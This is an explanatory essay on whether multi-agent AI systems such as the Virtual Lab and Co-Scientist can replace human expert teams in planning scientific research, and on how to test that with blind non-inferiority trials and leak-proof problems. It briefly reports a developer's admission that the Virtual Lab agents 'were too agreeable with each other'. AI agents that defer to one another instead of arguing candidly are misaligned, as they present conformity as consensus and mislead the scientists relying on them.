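# Can teams of AI agents replace human expert teams in planning scientific research, and how to test it

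## How a team of simulated experts plans research

Since 2024, several research groups have built software in which language models each play a member of a scientific team. A scientist types in a problem, and the models discuss it and produce a proposal for what to investigate and how. The two most prominent systems are the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco (a nonprofit research centre) introduced in November 2024, and Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025. Su et al. (2025) describe a similar system, VirSci, whose agents generate, evaluate and refine research ideas together, and *TianJi* (2026) applies the design to atmospheric science.

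Builders of such teams don't usually ask whether the teams' plans could replace those of human experts. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced access for individual researchers, presents the system as a partner and "not a replacement for scientific or clinical expertise". CZ Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* nonetheless recommends the Virtual Lab to a molecular biologist who needs a virologist, an immunologist and a bioinformatician but lacks the money or contacts to recruit them. For that biologist, the simulated team takes the place of a real one, so somebody has to judge whether its plan is good enough to spend money on.

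### What goes into a research plan

A research plan states, before the work starts, the question, hypotheses, methods, controls (comparison conditions that help show what caused an effect), resources, timeline and risks. *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?* (Jones, 2025), a feature in *Nature*, describes a cancer researcher, Francisco Barriga of the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology in Barcelona, who wanted to test how type I interferons, a family of immune signalling proteins, affect tumours and immune cells in mice. A plan for this has to settle which interferons differ enough to test separately, which strain of mouse is a fair model of the human disease, which animals get the treatment, and how few animals are enough to give an answer. Comparing protein sequences settles the first point, but the second takes experience with mice, and few people are good at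 both.

Machine-written plans can describe methods in detail. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reprints a plan to test a compound called KIRA6 against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The plan specifies eight concentrations from 100 nanomolar to 10 micromolar, an exposure time of 48 to 72 hours, a comparison with cells that receive only the solvent, and an existing drug as a positive control. It then lists thirteen lines of experiment, up to studies in mice, but gives no budget or timetable.

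Those omissions are in areas where human teams have an advantage that has little to do with textbook knowledge. John Pak, who runs the Biohub laboratory that tested the Virtual Lab's designs, told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, 2026) that the agents have little information about his laboratory's capabilities, its equipment or its members' interests. People in a laboratory also remember which experiments failed. Co-Scientist mostly lacks this information because it reads open-access literature and, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge, has little access to negative results.

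The more familiar reason for using a team is breadth of expertise. Kyle Swanson, the Stanford doctoral student who led the Virtual Lab study, said in the same article that drug discovery projects always made the most progress when biologists, chemists and computer scientists were all present. The Virtual Lab was designed to reproduce that effect in software.

### Agents and simulated experts

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which acts over several steps instead of answering once. In McKinsey's interview *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*, Zou, the Stanford professor whose group built the Virtual Lab, gives the example of a model that can run AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein structures, much as a human scientist would. An agent team is two or more agents that exchange messages to produce one result. Biomni,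 the general-purpose biomedical agent in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), can also analyse data and design experiments, but it is a single agent rather than a team.

A simulated expert is an agent instructed to act as a specialist, such as an immunologist, usually without any added training. In the version of the Virtual Lab that *Nature*'s testers used, the "immunologist" and the "computer scientist" were the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, given two different short descriptions. Unlike human specialists, simulated experts therefore have the same knowledge by default. The role can still change which parts of that knowledge the model uses on a problem, and Swanson's case for the design is that different roles draw out different information.

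Zou's group has tried to train agents for their roles. *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, a set of lecture slides by Zou, describes a "school" for agents. An agent starts from a list of topics, writes its own search queries, selects papers and summarises them. It is then fine-tuned on the summaries (further training that adjusts the model's internal weights) and takes a multiple-choice quiz. Zou told McKinsey that agents that do badly go back for more training. When Jones wrote in mid-2025, the group was still working on this kind of training, and the testers' agents had only roles.

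### A meeting in the Virtual Lab

A person first gives a scientific problem to a principal investigator agent, which plays the role of the professor who runs a laboratory. This agent decides which specialists the problem needs. The project that made the system known was to design molecules that bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. For it, the principal investigator created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning, according to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems*. Every project also has a critic, a generalist agent instructed to look for errors and weak arguments. Users can add other agents of any kind.

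Accounts differ on who sets the agenda. The developers write in the README of the project's code, *Virtual Lab*, that the human researcher does. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) credit the principal investigator agent in a commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. Both could be right, judging by the part of the transcript of Barriga's test that Jones reprints. Barriga supplied the task, and the principal investigator agent opened the meeting by splitting it into four topics and assigning the work. It asked the computer scientist which interferons differ most in sequence, and the immunologist and cancer biologists what the literature has on tumours and immune cells. It also invited views on whether a common laboratory strain of mouse was the best choice, and asked the critic to check the controls.

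The specialists then contribute in a fixed order, with the critic last. Each contribution is a separate call to the language model, with the discussion so far as input, so the second specialist responds to the first as well as to the agenda. After the critic raises objections, the principal investigator agent synthesizes the contributions and asks the team follow-up questions. The cycle repeats as many times as the user has chosen, and the principal investigator agent ends with a summary and an answer to the agenda. The whole process takes seconds or minutes.

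Other systems order the agents' contributions differently. In TianJi, the researcher agents first retrieve relevant papers and propose their own hypotheses without debate. They argue only in later rounds, and a host agent scores the hypotheses after each round for scientific soundness, rationality, novelty and effectiveness. A chief scientist agent then makes the final choice. Independent first proposals give the team more than one starting point. In a Virtual Lab meeting, the first specialist's contribution can influence all later ones, and Swanson conceded to The Stanford Daily that the agents "were too agreeable with each other".

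The Virtual Lab gets variety from a different source, the randomness in a language model's output, which makes each discussion of the same agenda somewhat different. Zou's slides show five meetings running in parallel on one agenda, after which the principal investigator agent merges the results. Zou regards this process, along with the critic, as protection against mistakes. It should work well on mistakes that occur in only one of the five meetings. But an error learned in training would probably appear in all five, and would then look like a consensus in the merged summary.

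The agents also hold individual meetings, in which one agent works on a narrow task, such as writing code, with feedback from the human researcher, the critic or the principal investigator agent. The COVID-19 project alternated between team and individual meetings. In the first team meeting, the agents chose to work with nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, reasoning that smaller molecules are easier to model reliably on a computer. They picked four existing nanobodies to modify. The researchers next asked the team to select software for the redesign. It chose ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, to pick promising mutations; AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how each nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein; and Rosetta to estimate how strongly the two would bind. Individual agents wrote the code to link these programs. The project produced 92 designs for Pak's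 laboratory to test. The core planning took one to two hours of agent discussion, and Zou puts the cost of the agents' work at a few hundred dollars.

### What the people still did

CZ Biohub reports that the human researchers' words made up only about 1% of the conversations. Stanford University reports Zou's estimate that the group's human members intervene about 1% of the time. Retellings tend to confuse the two measures.

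Neither number measures how much of the plan came from people. A word count gives the choice of problem about the same weight as the principal investigator agent's opening line to Barriga's team, "Thank you all for joining this important meeting." People chose the problem and the budget, gave the agents access to tools requested in their output, and made and tested the proteins. In an open review of the project's preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, posted on the site PREreview, the reviewers point out that humans also had to correct errors, including basic file-handling problems, and prompt the system step by step as it moved from ESM to AlphaFold to Rosetta. They find it unclear how many of the agents' words, which made up 99% of the total, were useful, and see no stated reason for the number of parallel meetings or the structure of the agendas.

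The agendas matter more than their length suggests. Kim and colleagues judge that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people write them, and that this takes care similar to designing an experiment. A researcher who knows the field well enough to ask for "binders to recent variants, within this budget" has already done part of the planning. So the 1% figure is good evidence that the agents produced nearly all the text, but weak evidence that they could have managed without the humans.

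### Co-Scientist: functions instead of specialities

Google's Co-Scientist divides the work by function rather than by discipline, and its users cannot appoint specialists such as an immunologist or a chemist. It has six kinds of agent, all running on Google's Gemini model, and each performs one function in developing ideas: generation, reflection, ranking, evolution, proximity checking or meta-review. A supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks and assigns them to the other agents, which run at the same time. The generation agent still resembles a simulated expert, because one of its prompts describes the model as an expert in discussion with other experts, though it doesn't name anyone's discipline.

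Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the process with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The scientist writes a goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers attached, and the system converts it into a short list of preferences, desired attributes and constraints. The generation agent then searches the web or simulates a debate, and proposes a hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis is that stress inside a cell chemically alters proteins in the pores of its nucleus, and the altered proteins then trap TDP-43, a protein that clumps in the wrong place in most people with ALS.

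The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review, without searching the literature, to remove obviously flawed ideas. In a fuller review, it checks correctness and novelty against published papers. In a third, it breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each separately. One serious criticism of the ALS hypothesis was that it gave no strong reason why the damage should fall mainly on motor neurons.

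The ranking agent runs a tournament among the surviving hypotheses. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that duplicates are grouped together and similar hypotheses compete against each other. The evolution agent combines or simplifies the top-ranked hypotheses, or generates new ones that deliberately differ from them. It never overwrites an existing hypothesis. Each attempted improvement enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and should lose if it is worse than the original.

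The meta-review agent looks for faults that recur across all the reviews and debates, and the system adds its findings to the other agents' prompts for the next cycle. Suppose 90% of reviews mention that a proposed ALS drug may not get from the blood into the brain. The added feedback is meant to make the agents check for this problem in every later review. This process changes the agents' instructions but not the model's weights. At the end, the meta-review agent condenses the top-ranked ideas into a research overview with suggested experiments, and can lay it out in the format the US National Institutes of Health uses for the aims of a grant application.

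People can also add their own hypotheses to the tournament, write reviews and revise the goal. For the leukaemia project, Gottweis and colleagues report that a clinician spent less than an hour writing the prompt and roughly three hours reviewing the output and choosing candidates. The choice can depend on who makes it. Ritu Raman, a tissue engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received 20 experimental approaches from Co-Scientist, some outside Raman's expertise, and pursued a familiar one. Raman told Jones that another person with the same list might have run a different experiment.

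### How the tournament ranks ideas

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from competitive chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 points. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the standard Elo formula gives A's expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one result can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

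This example uses an invented step size of 32. When two new hypotheses rated 1200 are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and rises to 1216, and the loser drops to 1184. Later, a hypothesis that has reached 1400 is compared with a new one rated 1200. The higher-rated hypothesis now has an expected score of about 0.76. If it wins, it gains fewer than 8 points, because it was expected to win. If it loses, it falls by about 24 points to 1376, and the new one rises to 1224. Strong new hypotheses can therefore rise quickly without being compared with all the others, which matters when there are too many to compare every pair.

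Co-Scientist rates hypotheses through matches, much as chess rates players, but a language model decides who wins. For top-ranked hypotheses, the ranking agent simulates a panel of experts who debate the two candidates, typically for three to five turns, and then name the better one. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison. New and leading hypotheses have priority for matches. The resulting rating reflects which ideas the model prefers relative to others in the same pool. A hypothesis can reach a rating of 1400 because it is right, because it is well written, or because the competing hypotheses were poor. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating rests on automatic evaluation and not on independent ground truth.

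### What scientists made of it

For the *Nature* feature, Jones asked a few scientists to try the Virtual Lab through a simplified web interface. Thomas Montine, a Stanford pathologist who studies cognitive impairment, built a team of six characters, including neuroscientists, a neuropharmacologist and a medicinal chemist. Montine asked them about gaps in knowledge, barriers to progress and hypotheses to test in the search for Alzheimer's treatments, all of which a grant application has to cover. Within minutes, the system produced a transcript of more than 10,000 words. "It went further than a postdoc would on a first try," Montine said of the grant answers. Montine also praised the summary of current knowledge, though Jones notes that other language-model systems also do this well.

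Barriga, who had no coding skills and little experience with AI, was hesitant to try the system and tested it on a topic he knew thoroughly. The team proposed what he would have done himself, "the right models, the right experiments". He was less impressed by the agents' conversation. They took turns, often spoke in numbered lists, and never interrupted or argued. He missed the leaps of intuition that come from a chance talk with a colleague in another field. He doubted that the system would change his daily work, but thought his doctoral students might consult it when he was too busy.

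Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at Boston Children's Hospital who works on rare diseases, used the Virtual Lab to criticise a draft paper. The agents suggested asking the patients where the research should go next. Brownstein was embarrassed not to have thought of it, and the colleagues who had read the draft had not mentioned it. Jones observes that a simple checklist might have prompted the same idea. Brownstein also warned that users need to be experts to catch errors. She had previously lost time to chatbots' incorrect summaries of papers.

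I would not expect competent scientists to be this positive about an exercise that lacked substance. Barriga's opinion carries some weight because he knew the subject so well.

Still, these impressions cannot settle whether the plans match those of experts. Nobody gave the same task to a human team or a single chatbot. The testers knew they were reading machine output, applied no common criteria, and ran none of the suggested experiments. Montine compared the output with an imagined first draft by a postdoc, which is a lower standard than a finished plan from a group of specialists. Barriga compared it with his own judgement, but a plan that an expert recognises at once may be sound or may repeat what the field has already published. Neither test could reveal a mistake that the tester would also have made.

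The trials also used models that have long been superseded, GPT-4o in the Virtual Lab and Gemini 2.0 in Co-Scientist. In the revised version of their paper, Gottweis and colleagues say the same framework could run on Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 or Opus 4.6, and they expect better hypotheses from these models. The testers' opinions, favourable or not, apply only to the older models, even though the meeting procedure and the tournament can be used unchanged with newer ones.

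## Stating what would count as substitution

The question of whether agent teams can replace human experts is too vague to answer, because almost any result would fit some reading of it. A system that plans a routine drug screen as well as two doctoral students has replaced those students, while a system that may be more impressive has replaced nobody if it plans a vaccine programme slightly worse than the best virologists. An experiment can refute a more specific substitution claim, which is that for a stated kind of problem, an agent team's plans are no worse than a human expert team's by more than a stated margin. Whoever makes the claim has to define its terms before anyone writes a plan.

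The definition of substitution should specify a narrow kind of problem, since skill at one kind may not carry over to another. Choosing software to redesign a nanobody takes different knowledge from choosing a strain of mouse. A suitable description would be "laboratory projects in cell biology, at the point where a group has pilot data and must choose its next six months of experiments." A result would then apply only to those projects.

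The comparison team should consist of people a laboratory would really ask, which excludes the postdoc Montine imagines. It could be, for example, four specialists who cover the disciplines involved, at least one of whom has run the main type of experiment.

Time and tools are harder to equalise. Agents finish in minutes or hours and people need days, so equal hours would make little sense. It is fairer to give each side what it would get in practice, such as two working days for the people and a fixed computing budget for the agents. Both sides would have the same files, access to the literature and spending limit for the experiments. The organisers also need to decide whether the human team may use chatbots, as many scientists now do. If it may, the study no longer compares people with machines.

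The outcome could be a quality score from specialists who do not know who wrote each plan, though this score is only a proxy for what would happen in the laboratory. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) had single agents plan experiments and then run them in software copies of real laboratories. Decisions that Claude Opus 5.5 had stated in full in its plan received 87% of the available score in the run, but decisions missing from the plan still received 62%. Someone who read only the plan would have penalized many of those omissions too heavily.

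### Replacing the team, replacing a member, or helping

AI "doing the work of experts" can mean three things. The strongest claim is that agents replace the whole team. A weaker claim is that they replace some members, as CZ Biohub proposes for a molecular biologist who cannot recruit a virologist. The weakest is that they help a complete human team plan better or faster.

Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. Agents that catch an occasional oversight can help a good team but still write poor plans by themselves. Agents working alone could also match a human team yet add nothing when they join it, if they only know what the people know.

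Most builders claim that their systems help scientists, not that they replace them. Like Google DeepMind, the research organisation FutureHouse makes this more limited claim about Robin, its own multi-agent system for experimental biology, according to the press release in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) likewise has AI continuously review hypotheses against incoming results and keep the record, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. It would be unfair to fault these systems for failing a test of replacement that their builders never said they would pass. But a laboratory that uses them in place of specialists is assuming that they can replace those specialists, even if the builders don't claim this.

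For the biologist with no money for collaborators, the realistic alternative to agents is to plan alone. Agents could be well worth using there even if they fall far short of a real virologist, but that would not be evidence of substitution.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small, noisy study rarely produces enough evidence to reject it. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of equality would therefore reward researchers for collecting less data.

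Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. Let D be the true average difference in score, agent team minus human team, and let M be the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as "no worse". The two hypotheses are:

H0: D ≤ −M (the agents are worse by the margin or more)

H1: D > −M (any shortfall is smaller than the margin)

To rule out H0, the researcher must calculate a confidence interval for D and find that its lower end is above −M. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on software security that sets out the same test, cautions that passing is a decision with a controlled error rate, not proof that the true difference lies within the margin. Substitution doesn't require an upper limit on D, as full equivalence would, because agents whose plans are better than the experts' can still replace them.

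Medical researchers use this design when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only has to be about as good. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes one such trial, CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The investigators set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so even the unfavourable end was well inside the margin. The design also suits agent teams. Zou estimates that their work costs a few hundred dollars, so a plan that is no worse than the experts' would already be a gain.

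Whether AI teams count as substitutes then depends on the margin, meaning how much loss of quality is acceptable. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, the margin should be based on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and users for whom a wrong action would have very serious consequences should set it lower. For research plans, this means asking the people who pay for experiments how much quality they would give up. Their answer will be different for a week of cell culture than for a two-year study in monkeys.

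*CrownGen* (2025) provides a precedent for setting a margin on expert scores. It compared dental crowns designed with AI assistance against crowns designed entirely by experts, over 26 cases scored from 1 to 3. The margin was 5% of the scale's range, or 0.10 points. The study tested assistance rather than substitution, since people still worked on the AI-assisted crowns.

Another method bases the margin on how much experts disagree with one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborns, measures how far human raters differ and uses the smallest of the resulting bounds. To measure disagreement in research planning, a second human team could write plans for some of the same problems. This method holds agents to a standard that experts themselves meet, but it makes the test easiest to pass in fields where experts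 are least consistent. I would use it to check a margin chosen for practical reasons.

### An invented trial

Suppose that a group of funders collects 60 research problems of the kind described above. Four arms write a plan for every problem:

- a human expert team, without AI;
- an agent team;
- a single-agent baseline, which is one agent with the same model, tools and computing budget as the whole agent team;
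- a human expert team that also has the agent team at its disposal.

Specialists score each plan from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The main comparison, between the agent team and the human team, tests whether agents can replace human teams. Comparing the two human arms tests whether agents help human teams, and comparing the agent team with the single agent measures how much teamwork adds. Testing whether agents can replace some members of a human team would take a fifth arm, in which a simulated expert fills one member's place, such as the immunologist's.

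No one can work in both human arms on the same problem, because they would carry ideas from one plan into the other. If each team has four specialists working for two days, the human arms alone need 960 person-days (60 problems × 2 arms × 4 people × 2 days). The amount of labor required is a large part of why researchers seldom run such trials.

Sixty is close to the minimum. Because every arm plans every problem, the analysis can subtract the human team's score from the agent team's on each problem, which removes the effect of some problems being harder than others. Assume that these paired differences have a standard deviation s of 0.8 points and that the funders accept a margin M of 0.3. They want at most a 2.5% chance of passing an agent team that is really 0.3 points worse, and an 80% chance (the power) of passing one that is really equal. The usual formula for the number of problems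 is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / M)² = (2.80 × 0.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 56

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the researchers must estimate s from the data, a small correction raises the number of problems to about 58. Using 60 leaves a little room in case a problem drops out.

With 60 problems, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 points either side of the observed mean difference. With eight, it extends about 0.67. These invented results show how the two kinds of test can part ways:

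| Problems | Mean difference | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.05 | −0.26 to +0.16 | No significant difference | Shown |
| 60 | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.06 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 60 | −0.25 | −0.46 to −0.04 | Agents worse | Not shown |
| 8 | −0.50 | −1.17 to +0.17 | No significant difference | Not shown |

In the last row, the agents score half a point lower than the experts, and the data are compatible with a shortfall of more than a full point. Someone summarizing this result carelessly could still report that the groups "did not differ significantly". With only eight problems, the agent team would have to outscore the experts by more than 0.37 points to show that it was no worse.

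The number of problems needed is sensitive to the assumptions. If the agents are truly 0.1 points worse, a difference the funders would accept, a trial with 60 problems has only about an even chance of showing non-inferiority, and 80% power would take 126 problems. A stricter margin of 0.2, which is *CrownGen*'s 5% applied to a scale from 1 to 5, would also take 126 problems, even if the teams are equal.

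Extra raters make each score more reliable but do not increase the number of research problems tested. Ten problems from one laboratory also do not count as ten independent ones, because they share data, equipment and habits of thought. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends an analysis that preserves this dependence and a main comparison registered in advance. Without that registration, a team with three comparisons and several scores to choose from could probably find a result that passes.

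### Choosing problems whose answers cannot leak

Leakage means the answer reaches the system through its training data, its prompt or a search. A plan that repeats a published study may look excellent to a rater without being evidence that the system can plan.

Testing a model only on papers published after its knowledge cutoff, the date where its developer says its knowledge ends, is a weak precaution because the model may still guess their findings. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after the model's cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but where a paper had found an effect, it matched the effect's direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. Where a paper had found no effect, the model was right only 16% of the time and usually predicted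 a significant effect.

Most of this is probably good guessing, not leakage. Researchers often ask questions whose answers they half expect, and journals prefer positive results. But a trial built from such papers would reward a system for knowing what a field expects, whereas a planner who saves a laboratory money often does so by foreseeing that the expected effect won't appear.

Li and colleagues removed questions whose answers the model predicted, and kept 25 tasks after further exclusions. In a substitution trial, that screen would be unfair to the agents, because many ordinary research questions have predictable answers. It seems better to keep those questions and have the same model answer every problem without tools or files, to show how much the planning added. The eight single models that Li and colleagues tested had pass rates of 24–51% without data or tools and 56–95% with them.

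Unpublished projects are safer because agents cannot find them online. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, obtained research directions from the scientists who had thought of them, and could therefore let the agents use the internet. Gottweis and colleagues also used an unpublished result when they tested Co-Scientist on gene transfer between bacteria. But such projects are scarce. The private part of *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which draws on confidential laboratory campaigns, has only 16 tasks from four series of experiments, so its uncertainty intervals are wide. Collecting sixty problems would require many laboratories to share plans that they have good reason to keep confidential.

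Organisers can also use finished projects if they cut the record at a decision point. They give the planners everything the laboratory knew up to that date and hold back what it did and found next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks this way in *LabBench*, and Wan and Zhu built 52. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark made from interrupted research sessions, acknowledges that the file can lack context the original researcher had, and that removing names can remove clues. The human arm should therefore consist of outside experts who read the same file, not the original team, who would remember what the file leaves out. Raters should not treat the laboratory's actual next step as the only right answer, because it may have been a mistake.

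Wan and Zhu also tested directly whether their models remembered the sources. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled none of the 52 conclusions but worked out two, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one. In a second check, they changed the hidden facts of a laboratory but left the handed-over file unchanged. An agent that relied on memory would still give the published conclusion. In eight of the ten altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new facts.

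Search needs separate controls. Li and colleagues filtered results by date and then checked the dates again, because databases sometimes enter 1 January when the exact day is missing. They also blocked the target papers and later papers that cited them. None of the 8,071 records the tools returned was dated after the cutoff. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for these controls, since models still use knowledge from after the cutoff when it is relevant.

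Automatic detectors can search the logs afterwards, but people have to read what the detectors flag. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, a deliberately oversensitive text search raised 348 alerts across seven tasks, and a human reader found no real leaks among them. The search flagged the phrase "ground truth", for example, which the agents used for their own test cases. *DoGBench* (2026), which covers software documentation, flags answers that resemble the hidden one, and its reviewers also judged every alert false.

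Exact matching can also miss a leak that has been paraphrased. If the laboratory's notebook reads "switch to a milder detergent", a leaked plan might recommend "a gentler surfactant". A second language model can compare meanings, but a good plan should often agree with what a good laboratory did, so similarity alone is weak evidence of a leak. Matching arbitrary details are stronger evidence, such as the laboratory's odd incubation time of 11 days appearing in a plan when nothing in the file points to it. The human arms also need a check, because specialists hear about unpublished work at conferences. Specialists should report any problem they recognise so that the organisers can reassign it.

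### The duties that a score leaves out

Some scientists would reject the trial's premise, because planning research involves more than writing a good plan. When *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026, it also ran an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Other writers have argued for that view in detail. Their arguments concern three duties: choosing the question, knowing the laboratory, and taking responsibility for the result.

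Every arm of the trial receives its question, so the trial cannot measure how well a team chooses one. *AI and authorship* argues for "augmentation without abdication", meaning that people must author the questions, choices and interpretations, not just approve what a machine has directed. A note on AI in *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper, gives a practical reason for concern. Models never learn from the rejected grants and abandoned notebooks that train a scientist, and Co-Scientist's shortage of negative results is part of this wider gap. The note cites evidence that AI systems may be less likely than people to propose that an effect does not exist. GPT-6 Sol's poor record on null findings is consistent with that, though it was predicting results, not choosing questions.

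The argument about knowing the laboratory rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from hands-on experience and struggle to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins takes this argument furthest in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins grants that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, but argues that deciding what counts as data requires engagement with the world and membership of a community of practising scientists.

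That may be so, but critics can be too quick to blame a lack of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of what looks like missing tacit knowledge is therefore ordinary error, which better models can correct. If missing tacit knowledge does spoil a plan, a trial can detect it, because experienced raters should notice the problem or the experiment should fail.

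Accountability is different, because better plans would not supply it. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop caused the damage, but the parent who failed to supervise may have to answer for it. On their view, AI agents are like the child because they lack the understanding of duty, and the motivation to act on it, that responsibility requires. They accept that this is philosophically controversial. However, if data prove irreproducible or a flawed analysis harms patients, somebody has to answer for it, and at present only a person can.

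The strongest counterargument is the pace of automation. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* holds that AI is close to completing the whole cycle from hypothesis to validation with little human intervention. The paper still proposes keeping people involved through graded autonomy, in which systems run the cycle at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities and to mechanisms that people can verify.

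Laboratory heads are already responsible for plans that postdocs, statisticians and contractors wrote. So I think the argument from accountability rules out research without people, but not the narrower claim that AI teams can replace expert teams in planning research, provided that a person chooses the question and is responsible for the plan.

That proviso has to mean more than a signature. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists causal control, such as the ability to prevent a bad outcome, as one condition of responsibility. A scientist who cannot follow a plan has little such control. *AI and the PI* describes laboratory heads who remain accountable for AI-assisted work while the path from question to result becomes harder to inspect. The invented trial should therefore record how long a named scientist needs to understand each plan well enough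 to take responsibility for it, and count those hours as part of the work of producing the plan. If the agents write a plan in an hour and the laboratory head then spends three days checking it, much of the experts' work has moved to the laboratory head.

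## Comparing the plans with those of human experts

The main comparison in the hypothetical trial needs reviewers who score each plan without knowing who wrote it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial comparing a team of human experts with a team of AI agents, at least among the preprints where most of this research first appears.

Two studies come close to comparing research plans by teams of AI agents with those by teams of human experts. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers score real research plans, but each plan came from one scientist or one language model. The reviewers rated the scientists' and the models' plans about equally. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared agent teams with human teams,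 but on short brainstorming problems such as plastic waste. Human judges rated the agent teams' ideas far above the human teams'.

### How to run a blind comparison

Many of the controls for such a study come from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote research ideas and 79 reviewed them, with 24 doing both. A single agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the machine ideas. That model is long out of date, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still worth copying.

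The human experts and the agents should start from the same brief, because otherwise reviewers might compare the topics instead of the plans. In Si and colleagues' study, each human writer chose one of seven topics, and the agent then produced an idea on the same topic. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 one-page proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without. Human reviewers saw no significant difference in quality, but the two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases. Differences between the questions could therefore have hidden an effect or created one.

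The human and AI teams should use the same template, so that reviewers don't reward one side for a section the other didn't know to include. Si and colleagues' template asked for a title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiments, test cases and a fallback plan. The template should also limit length, because a longer plan can cover more risks or simply look more thorough. In their study, the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

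A time limit alone does not ensure equal effort. The human writers had ten days but spent 5.5 hours on average, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. Most thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest, so the study compared typical human ideas with the agent's top picks.

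The time limit can decide which side wins. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents from around early 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks under short time limits but lost under long ones. A planning trial should at least record the hours people actually worked. It could also collect each human plan twice, for example after half a day and after two days.

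The organisers then make the writing style uniform. Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every idea in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal kept its original content. In a small test, expert judges tried to tell the rewritten human and machine ideas apart and were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Each reviewer should read the plans in a different random order. Hu and colleagues used one random order for all five of their judges, so an idea that came after a brilliant one did so for every judge. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a platform on which experts compare pairs of AI-written proposals, randomises which proposal appears first and sends each pair to someone who knows the topic. If possible, reviewers also shouldn't see all the plans for one problem side by side, because they may guess by elimination which ones are AI-written. One of Liu and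 colleagues' reviewers labelled a plan as AI-written because they had "already selected two humans".

After scoring a plan, the reviewer guesses who wrote it and explains the guess. Scoring should come first because a reviewer who thinks a machine wrote the plan may score it differently.

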